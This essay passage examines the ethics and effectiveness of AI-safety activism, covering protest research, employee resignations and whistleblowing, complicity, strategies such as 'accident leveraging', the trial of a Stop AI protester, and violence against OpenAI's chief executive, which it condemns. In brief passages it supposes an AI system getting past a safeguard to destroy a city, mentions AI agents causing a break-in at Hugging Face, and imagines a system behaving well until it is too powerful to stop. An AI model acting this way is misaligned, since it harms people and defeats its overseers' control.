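In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. In counties close to non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Peaceful protest drew the most sympathetic attention when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Violence by protesters shifted news coverage towards crime and disorder, and probably moved white voters towards the Republicans in 1968.

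More recent protests have usually had less effect. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons examined fourteen movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects such as guns, immigration and the environment. They compared survey responses from before and after each movement began, and between places with more and fewer protests. The protests produced a lot of online activity, but only the Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd shifted opinion and votes. For the other movements, the estimated effects were close to zero and precise enough to rule out large ones.

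The Tea Party result is less encouraging for AI campaigners than it looks, because the conditions were different. Hundreds of thousands of people attended those rallies, and they had a party ready to take up their cause. AI marches draw hundreds, and when people marched in July 2026 neither American party had a clear advantage on the issue. Wasow's result depends partly on repression, which the San Francisco marchers did not face. According to rf-news, the police closed streets for them and there were no clashes. Going by Gethin and Pons, the best guide here, another march is unlikely to change national opinion enough for a survey to detect.

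However, AI campaigners may not need to change many opinions, because most Americans already think that AI is developing too fast. Campaigners lack legislators who feel pressure to act, and a study of public attitudes may not measure that pressure. Trazzi told Transformer that the task is less to convince people than to tell them they have a voice with their representatives. If he is right, a march helps mainly when marchers contact their representatives afterwards. The Michigan experiment tested a much smaller and easier act than a march, and found an effect on actual votes.

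A bigger movement could also do harm. The policy writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, argues that a broad coalition would confuse the debate with unworkable proposals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, thinks experts who argue this underestimate the public, but she takes the risk of party polarisation more seriously. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US shares that worry, because US climate policy became partisan as the climate movement grew. Republican voters currently want AI rules almost as much as Democrats do. A protest that made AI safety look like one party's cause could lose some of the Republican votes a law would need.

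### Resigning, refusing and speaking out

Unlike persuasion, non-cooperation takes something away from the activity, and employees have the most to withdraw. In 2018, thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* credits the workers with forcing Google out, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

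Some AI researchers have quit their jobs over catastrophic risk. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares without such a promise. Jan Leike, who led much of OpenAI's safety work, resigned the same year over its priorities and moved to Anthropic.

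These departures attracted attention but did not obviously slow AI development, and an earlier one may have sped it up. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They put more emphasis on safety research, but they also created another competitor.

Refusing a job is usually easier than leaving one. A graduate with several offers may lose some salary by turning down an AI company, while an engineer with a mortgage and a visa tied to her employer could lose her home and her right to stay in the country if she quits. If the duty is one of reform, the engineer therefore has a stronger excuse, because Rawls limits how much sacrifice that duty can demand. Her excuse is weaker if she is directly taking part in a wrong, because the duty not to harm others can demand more of her.

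The leverage employees have from withholding labour may also shrink. According to Nolan, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code its engineers add to the company's software. As AI does more of the work, a company loses less when an employee leaves, so employees who intend to use their leverage have some reason not to wait.

Unlike resigning silently, whistleblowing supports the reform part of the duty, because a legislature cannot knowingly authorise a risk that companies have hidden from it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter saying that they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns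 with anyone except the companies at fault, and asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk. California has since given some legal protection to staff who report catastrophic dangers.

A confidentiality agreement is a promise, and in Rawls's terms it creates an obligation that other citizens do not have. It would be wrong to publish a company's trade secrets just to make a point. But a promise to protect a product design hardly covers evidence that the product could kill people, and an employee can often report to a regulator without going public. Nearly a quarter of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day withheld their names, although their employers later endorsed it. This suggests that many staff still fear the consequences of speaking out.

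Customers have far less to withdraw. QuitGPT, one of the groups behind the July march, asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It began in early 2026 largely over OpenAI's politics, including a donation by its president, Greg Brockman, to a fund supporting Trump. A customer who cancels a $20-a-month subscription costs OpenAI $240 a year. If she then pays for Claude, her money goes to Anthropic, another frontier developer. Switching makes sense as a protest against a donation but does little about a risk that every frontier developer creates. To stop funding that risk, she would have to give up frontier models altogether, and OpenAI would notice only if a great many people did the same.

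Investors face a similar limit. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, so any saver can now refuse to buy them, but someone else can buy the same stake instead.

### Complicity and the case for staying

According to the argument from complicity, a person can have reason to refuse to cooperate even if the refusal changes little. Christopher Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, argues that people are accountable for a harm when they intentionally take part in the joint activity that causes it. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which every crew took part in causing the firestorm, though there were so many aircraft that no single crew made a noticeable difference to it. On this view, an engineer who helps to train a dangerous model would share responsibility for the risk, even if the company could replace her within a month.

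An employee's complicity also depends on her role, since someone who designs the training method takes part more fully than someone who cooks in the staff canteen. The argument also assumes that the joint activity is wrong. If AI development turned out to be a fair exchange of risk, she would not be complicit in any wrong.

The usual reply is that careful people should stay, because less careful people will otherwise take their places. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, opposes chemical and biological weapons but hears of a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses it, the man who takes it instead will pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should apparently accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out each person's special responsibility for what he himself does.

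George could slow the development of weapons only by doing his job badly. An AI researcher has a better option, because some jobs at AI companies involve looking for dangers. She might test whether a model deceives its overseers and publish the results. Transformer reports that safety researchers have persuaded companies to devote significant computing power to such work. The employees' letter also supports staying, since people who had resigned in 2025 could not have signed it as staff in 2026.

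But safety work can help the business it is meant to restrain. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, note that the alignment technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers was arguably crucial to making chatbots useful enough to sell. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for when a company points to its safety staff to reassure the public while it carries on as before. A careful researcher could therefore make the danger worse by lending her reputation to such a company.

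The reply is also too convenient to accept without conditions, since almost anyone can believe that her replacement would be worse. It is more persuasive from someone who can name a decision she changed, is free to speak in public, and decided in advance what would make her leave. It does little to justify staying for an engineer whose only task is to make models more powerful, unless she has real influence over how the company uses them. Her colleague in safety research may do more good by staying, and a graduate choosing between the two jobs can judge them differently.

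### Accidents, lost jobs and a lasting ban

Some philosophers think that none of this will be enough and that only a lasting ban on more powerful AI would keep people safe, but they disagree about what could produce one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, call a successful ban a "cultural plateau" and see three obstacles to it: people do not agree that AI threatens humanity, governments and companies want AI's benefits, and each will fear that the others will keep developing it.

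They think accidents could help with the first and third obstacles. A disaster might convince people of the danger and give governments something obvious to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused it. The accident would have to be large enough to frighten people but small enough to leave them able to respond. It would also have to be clearly caused by AI and have no easy technical fix. The airship industry never recovered from the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937, but no country has banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

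Safety work could make a larger disaster more likely by preventing a smaller one that would have alarmed people. Suppose that in 2030 a safeguard stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time. Cappelen and colleagues propose "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that an accident or near miss leads to a ban. They do not conclude that people should let such disasters happen.

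Kate Vredenburgh raises a moral objection. A regulator might believe that only an accident will win support for a ban, and so enforce safety rules loosely. If people die, he has used them as a mere means to protect others. If he had instead relaxed the rules to promote growth, and only foreseen the deaths, he would not have used people in this way, though relaxing the rules might be wrong for other reasons.

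In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they do not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They think a person allows an accident in that sense if, for example, others ordinarily expect her to help and she knows she could have prevented it. This seems a good defence for a campaigner, who can do her best to prevent a disaster and still have a bill ready in case one happens, as people who campaign for fire regulations do.

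The defence works less well for governments, because people do expect a regulator to protect them. In their original paper, the three philosophers suggest that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies pay after an accident over requiring licences beforehand, though they note that the payment rules are less likely to prevent accidents. A regulator who chose this weaker system for the sake of accident leveraging would come close to allowing accidents, on the philosophers' own definition.

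The break-in at Hugging Face is a small test of the theory. AI agents clearly caused it, and the three state legislators called the models' behaviour a warning shot. Afterwards, employees, executives and voters all showed more interest in slowing AI development, though public concern was already high. But no government banned anything, perhaps because nobody died and OpenAI could say it had shut away the prototype responsible.

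Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that a suitable accident will come. A dangerous system might behave well until it is too powerful to stop, and companies can describe a smaller failure as a fault they have repaired. They would rather rely on anger over lost jobs. If AI put people out of work quickly in many countries at once, labour movements might demand a ban on further AI research, which would also protect everyone from extinction.

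This plan works better if automation is fast, because gradual change lets workers find other jobs or blame themselves for losing the old ones. The two philosophers therefore suggest that campaigners might temporarily support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections or a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", they write. They admit that the strategy is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or make war more likely. But they think this is better than exploiting accidents, since people generally accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives proper notice.

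That comparison overlooks why the worker suffers. A firm that replaces a clerk does not need her to be miserable, and would lose nothing if she found a better job the next day. The strategy, however, works only if people like her suffer enough to revolt. Campaigners who blocked her unemployment support for that purpose would be using her as Vredenburgh's regulator uses the victims of an accident. They would also have to hide their reason from her. As Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge, the plan would need some people to speed up automation while others organised its victims, and it might collapse if the public found out. A duty to build just institutions can hardly require deceiving the people those institutions should protect, and Rawls's duty of mutual respect counts against such deception.

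The plan might not work anyway. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example in which unrest over jobs led to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed to stop it. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, but that ban covers only one job in one state. Angry workers in Europe would have little influence over China, and any country that kept automating would gain an economic advantage. Fast automation could also make a ban harder, because people would come to depend on the systems they wanted to give up.

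Workers can instead state their demands openly. In 2023, Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike partly over AI and won limits on how studios may use it. They did not try to stop AI research, and their contracts do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. But they fought for protections they wanted for themselves, and nobody had to make their lives worse first. A campaigner who wants unions to support safety tests for powerful models could begin by supporting the unions' own demands for notice, retraining and pay.

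## Breaking the law to stop AI development

On 22 February 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, was among them. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. OpenAI called 911, and police officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

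Kaufmyn could have condemned OpenAI from the pavement without breaking any law. To justify the blockade, she needs a reason to think it could achieve something that a lawful protest could not.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. She was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco and faced up to a year in jail. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that she was willing to accept the consequences. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent something worse. Mishaan also subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, but the court quashed the subpoena.

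Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who compares AI development to Russian roulette, testified for Kaufmyn. According to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*, he argued that companies should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees if they keep developing more capable AI. His testimony could help show that the danger was real, but could less easily show that chaining a door would reduce it.

In June 2026, the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. NDTV quotes the AI safety researcher David Krueger as saying that the jury had rejected the necessity defence. Jurors do not have to explain a verdict. They may have doubted the danger, or accepted it but thought that she had lawful ways to respond.

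Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the count of interfering with a business. Mishaan said this was because of issues under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and imposed fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She entered jail on 14 August. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but there seem to be no reports of an appeal against the convictions.

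Kaufmyn's conviction did not deter everyone. Four days before she went to jail, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours until police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

### What the necessity defence requires

The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), a standard jury instruction, lists six things that a defendant must show are each more likely true than not. Most are similar but not identical to conditions that philosophers place on justified law-breaking.

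| What the defendant must prove | Similar moral condition | How they can differ |
|---|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | Imminence | The last chance to prevent a catastrophe may come years before the catastrophe |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Last resort | Rawls accepts that lawful appeals have failed if the majority is immovable, even if people could make more of them |
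| Her act did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided | Proportion | An act may create little danger and still place an unfair burden on bystanders |
| She actually believed that the act was necessary | Sincerity | A protester may sincerely think her act is right without thinking it necessary |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Reasonable belief | Jurors may reject a forecast that some well-informed experts accept |
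| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | No close equivalent | An engineer who helped to create a danger may have more reason to stop it |

Organised protests usually fail the first test. Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist, filmed sick and injured hens at an egg farm. He took his concerns to the district attorney and the sheriff, who did nothing, and obtained a law professor's opinion that he could legally intervene. In May 2018, he and several hundred others entered the farm and removed some of the birds. In *People v. Hsiung* (2026), the California Court of Appeal held that he could not plead necessity, because the activists had planned the rescue and were not responding to a sudden emergency.

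Protesters who arrive with a chain and padlock have also planned ahead. They could reply, as one of Hsiung's supporters does in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer 2026), that an emergency is still an emergency when it lasts a long time. California courts have sometimes applied the necessity defence to lasting problems. One let a homeless man plead necessity to a charge of sleeping in a park because he could not afford anywhere else to sleep. Kaufmyn's position was different because the police had offered her a lawful place to protest.

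Judges also refuse the necessity defence when it would contradict a decision by lawmakers. A Californian who kept dozens of cats to save them from being put down could not plead necessity, because state law expressly permits the killing of unwanted cats. A prosecutor could make a similar argument about AI, since California regulates frontier developers but lets them keep developing it. A defendant might answer that lawmakers did not decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable when they passed a law about safety plans and incident reports.

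*Hsiung* may still help some protesters. The court held that an honest but mistaken belief in necessity could be relevant to whether a person intended to commit certain crimes, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business. It reversed two of Hsiung's three convictions because the trial judge had kept evidence of that belief from the jury. Kaufmyn was convicted of the same kind of trespass, but her jury appears to have heard her case for necessity, so she may have weaker grounds for appeal. The ruling may not last. California's attorney general objects that it turns a person's moral code into a defence, and Roemer reports that both sides have asked the state's Supreme Court to review the case.

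### What a conviction leaves open

A court can reject a necessity defence without deciding that the defendant acted wrongly. The Judicial Council of California describes the defence as a public policy decision not to punish someone who has committed a crime. Judges making that decision must consider everyone who might use the same defence. If sincere belief in a terrible evil were enough, anti-abortion protesters could use the defence to excuse blocking a clinic, which California law does not allow.

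The defence also suits acts of rescue better than acts of persuasion. A man who breaks a window to reach a child in a burning house prevents the harm himself. Kaufmyn said she wanted to "sound the alarm". A chain on one door could not by itself have prevented an AI catastrophe, so she could succeed only if other people responded. A court may therefore be right to reject her defence even if breaking the law to get people's attention is sometimes justified.

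Krueger said that Kaufmyn might go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks was also found guilty, after refusing to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955, and few people now think her conviction shows that she acted wrongly. But courts also convict people whose causes are bad, so the comparison doesn't show that Kaufmyn was right. Rawls thought an injustice should be clear to the public before people break the law over it, and Kaufmyn's verdict is at most weak evidence that the injustice she saw is not yet clear to them.

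### Limits on justified law-breaking

The Canadian philosopher Kimberley Brownlee defends a restrained kind of law-breaking. Brownlee (2023) wrote *Expert Report* for the trials of two climate activists in British Columbia, where the court accepted parts of it as evidence. She describes civil disobedience as a conscientious breach of the law that communicates a demand for change and tries to bring it about through deliberation rather than terror. People who practise it aim to minimise harm and give reasons for what they do.

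Her definition is looser than Rawls's. She does not require protesters to warn the authorities, because the police would often stop them. She does not require non-violence either, because a non-violent act such as an ambulance strike can cause more harm than minor damage to property. She also does not require loyalty to the legal system, because she thinks that would exclude Gandhi, who wanted to end British rule.

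Brownlee thinks climate activism that breaks the law is morally justified only if it has a just cause, is a last resort and shows parsimony, which limits the harm protesters may do. She also thinks such acts can make a democracy fairer. People with the most money and the greatest interest in keeping things as they are usually find it easiest to be heard. When activists break the law openly, journalists may put the activists' questions to politicians who have ignored them.

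Kaufmyn acted openly, gave her reasons and waited for the police, so her protest largely fits Brownlee's description. Unlike Parks, she had no objection to the law she broke. Brownlee accepts such "indirect" disobedience because breaking the law one opposes is sometimes impossible or unconscionable. She cites Rawls's example that nobody should commit treason to protest against a harsh treason law. Ordinary citizens opposed to AI development have even less to disobey, since no law orders them to help build AI.

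The claim that the blockade was a last resort is much weaker. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a strong AI safety bill, which gave campaigners some reason to think lawful methods would fail. But in September 2025, seven months after the blockade, he signed a weaker law on catastrophic risk. Campaigners could not have foreseen this, but one veto was poor evidence that the legislature and the public could not be persuaded.

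The district attorney said that the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety. A chained door can trap people inside during a fire, so whether using the chain was parsimonious depends partly on whether they had other ways out. Sitting in front of an unlocked door would have been safer and would have made much the same point.

Brownlee also supports a separate legal defence based on the demands of conviction, which she develops from the work of the legal scholar Jeremy Horder. It would excuse a person without declaring her act right. A jury could then think that Kaufmyn should have stayed on the pavement but, given her beliefs, did not deserve jail. The defence would be dangerous if it required only sincerity, because fanatics are also sincere. Brownlee applies it to non-violent activists who are willing to be seen and to bear the risks of acting on their convictions.

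Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* by defending some uncivil disobedience, including covert or evasive acts. She still requires resisters to pursue a legitimate goal, choose the least harmful course that could achieve it, and respect other people's basic interests, such as life and bodily safety. Under these conditions, an employee might justifiably leak hidden safety results anonymously, an uncivil act that need not injure anyone.

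Blockades raise a further problem, which Lai (2024), in *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons*, calls moral blackmail. Suppose a man wants a holiday and leaves his dog on the doorstep of a neighbour who has refused to look after it. She must either look after the dog or let it suffer. Protesters who lock themselves to a railway line can put the railway company in a similar position, because it must stop its trains or risk killing them.

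Lai argues that this is not blackmail if the company already had decisive reason to stop, and if the protesters risk only their own safety and use tactics proportionate to their goal. By this test, people who chain themselves together inside an abortion clinic commit moral blackmail if the clinic is doing nothing wrong. People who block coal trains are not blackmailing the company if it ought to stop shipping coal.

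Lai's test, applied to AI, depends on whether OpenAI was already wronging people by continuing its work. A protester who is mistaken about that may be blackmailing the company. Kaufmyn's blockade put little pressure of this kind on OpenAI, since the police could cut the chain without injuring anybody. Lai's argument is a stronger objection to blocking a road to protest against AI. Drivers cannot stop AI development, and if most of them already favour stricter rules, it is unclear what else the protesters are entitled to demand from them.

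### Whether catastrophic stakes permit more

In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, McLaughlin (2024) suggests that, given governments' persistent failure to cut emissions as justice requires, the possibility of extinction or global catastrophe may help to justify disruptive climate protests that moral and legal norms normally forbid. He is writing about what protesters may do, not about what they have a duty to do, and he leaves open exactly which acts would be permitted.

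McLaughlin thinks serious injustice can justify uncivil disobedience even without a threat of extinction. He adds that even Rawls demands civility only in nearly just states, and that countries with high emissions are unlikely to qualify. The scale of the danger therefore matters mainly for deciding which uncivil acts are permissible and when.

McLaughlin discusses the writer Andreas Malm, who weighs property rights against a threat so great that its weight "must tend towards the infinite". Malm and other radical environmentalists defend much more limited acts than this language suggests. One of Malm's examples is letting down the tyres of large cars and telling the owners. McLaughlin notes that these writers overwhelmingly reject violence against people.

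He also reports a worry that an appeal to extinction can look like "a blank cheque". For example, an activist who believes that an act has a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people can claim that it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If only the expected number of lives mattered, she could then justify killing thousands of people based on a guess that nobody can check. By the same reasoning, someone who believed that only advanced AI could save humanity from another threat could justify killing her. High stakes can strengthen the case for a restrained act, but the act must still meet the other conditions.

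In some ways McLaughlin's argument applies more naturally to AI than to climate change. Toby Ord considers AI a serious threat to humanity's survival, but finds it hard to see how even 13°C of warming could directly threaten it. McLaughlin doubts such confident claims about the climate, because warming could also lead to war, disease and the collapse of societies.

The failure of governments is easier to establish for climate change than for AI. Governments agreed on a target of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and their pledged cuts fall short of it. They have never agreed on a maximum acceptable risk from AI. An AI campaigner who says her government has failed must therefore first show what it owed people, and she has to rely on more disputed forecasts. This makes a wide permission to break the law harder to defend for AI, even if the possible loss is greater.

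As in Rupert Read's case for climate protest, a right to break the law to stop AI development would not imply a duty to do so. Most people still have lawful ways to help, and Rawls's limit on how much people must sacrifice for justice would excuse them from risking jail.

The exceptions are most likely to involve people with special knowledge or little to lose. Brownlee mentions academic articles suggesting that doctors and scientists may be obliged to engage in civil disobedience over climate change, particularly in places like New Zealand, where they risk less by taking part. In the case of AI, an engineer might have test results showing that a system is about to cause a serious disaster. If the company has ignored her, the regulator has not replied, and the law forbids her to tell anyone else, with only a small fine as the penalty, she may well have a duty to break that law. A farmer who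 has heard frightening things about AI has no comparable duty to break the law by chaining an AI company's doors shut.

### The split between PauseAI and Stop AI

Stop AI exists because campaigners disagreed about breaking the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who founded it in 2024, had both been involved in PauseAI, which explicitly rejects illegal action. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to engage in civil disobedience. Stop AI also wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI development, whereas PauseAI wants a halt to dangerous frontier AI.

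Elmore describes her work as "democratic change through democratic means". A group can reasonably forbid its members to break the law even if it thinks doing so is sometimes justified. PauseAI, for example, asks legislators to meet its volunteers and vote for its proposals, and some legislators would refuse to deal with a group whose members trespass. Stop AI's supporters could answer that polite campaigning is too easy to ignore.

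Research on disruptive protest gives each side some support. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people learned about protests for various causes, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its members used tactics such as blocking a highway or damaging property, largely because they identified less with the protesters. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less.

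Yet a disruptive group may help a more moderate one. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants supported the moderate group more when another group in the movement used radical tactics, but not when it only made radical demands. The tactics apparently had this effect because they made the moderate group look reasonable by comparison.

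Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in a British survey conducted before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group. The survey could not rule out other explanations as firmly as an experiment can.

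If AI protest works in the same way, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI more popular and Stop AI less popular. But people have to be able to tell the two groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades, whereas few people have heard of either AI group, and their names are easy to confuse. AI campaigners also have more to lose from a backlash than campaigners for an unpopular cause, because most Americans already want AI development to slow down.

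### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

According to Goldman, he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public online forum over about two years. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence, though in one he wrote that it was "time to actually act". On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said he stopped using the forum after its members told him it would.

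In November 2025, Kirchner allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders after reportedly suggesting that the group abandon non-violence. OpenAI then told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place, because callers had warned the police that he was threatening to murder people there. He disappeared and was still missing when Goldman wrote in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 and remains committed to non-violence.

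The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, argues that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent should not be surprised when someone takes extreme action. She thinks such talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody tells them to be violent. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing violent extremists with people who ask for regulation or a pause. He thinks ignoring people's fears can also feed resentment, and points out that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

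These claims are compatible, since a frightening forecast might push one person towards violence while a lawful movement gives others an alternative to it. One attack cannot show how often either happens. Altman, like the campaigners, has talked about extinction, saying that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us". It would be unreasonable to ask people who sincerely believe this to keep quiet, but they can admit how uncertain their forecasts are and say plainly that the danger does not justify violence.

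None of the philosophical arguments for law-breaking supports the attack. It was not an attempt to persuade the public by restrained means, as Brownlee requires, and it showed no respect for life and bodily safety, as Delmas requires. Lai allows protesters to endanger only themselves. McLaughlin considers whether catastrophic stakes might permit more disruptive protest, but the acts he discusses target property and avoid harming people.

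The right to protect others from harm, which a defender of the attack might invoke instead, permits force only when it is necessary and likely to stop the danger. A bystander may use force to stop a man from playing Russian roulette on a sleeper, because disarming him ends the threat. But a company that lost its chief executive would appoint another, and its rivals would carry on. People who fear AI can still campaign for laws that would bind all the companies. A fire could also kill relatives, neighbours and firefighters, who are not imposing the risk.

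Violence can also hinder that lawful work. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, journalists were asking her about the firebombing.
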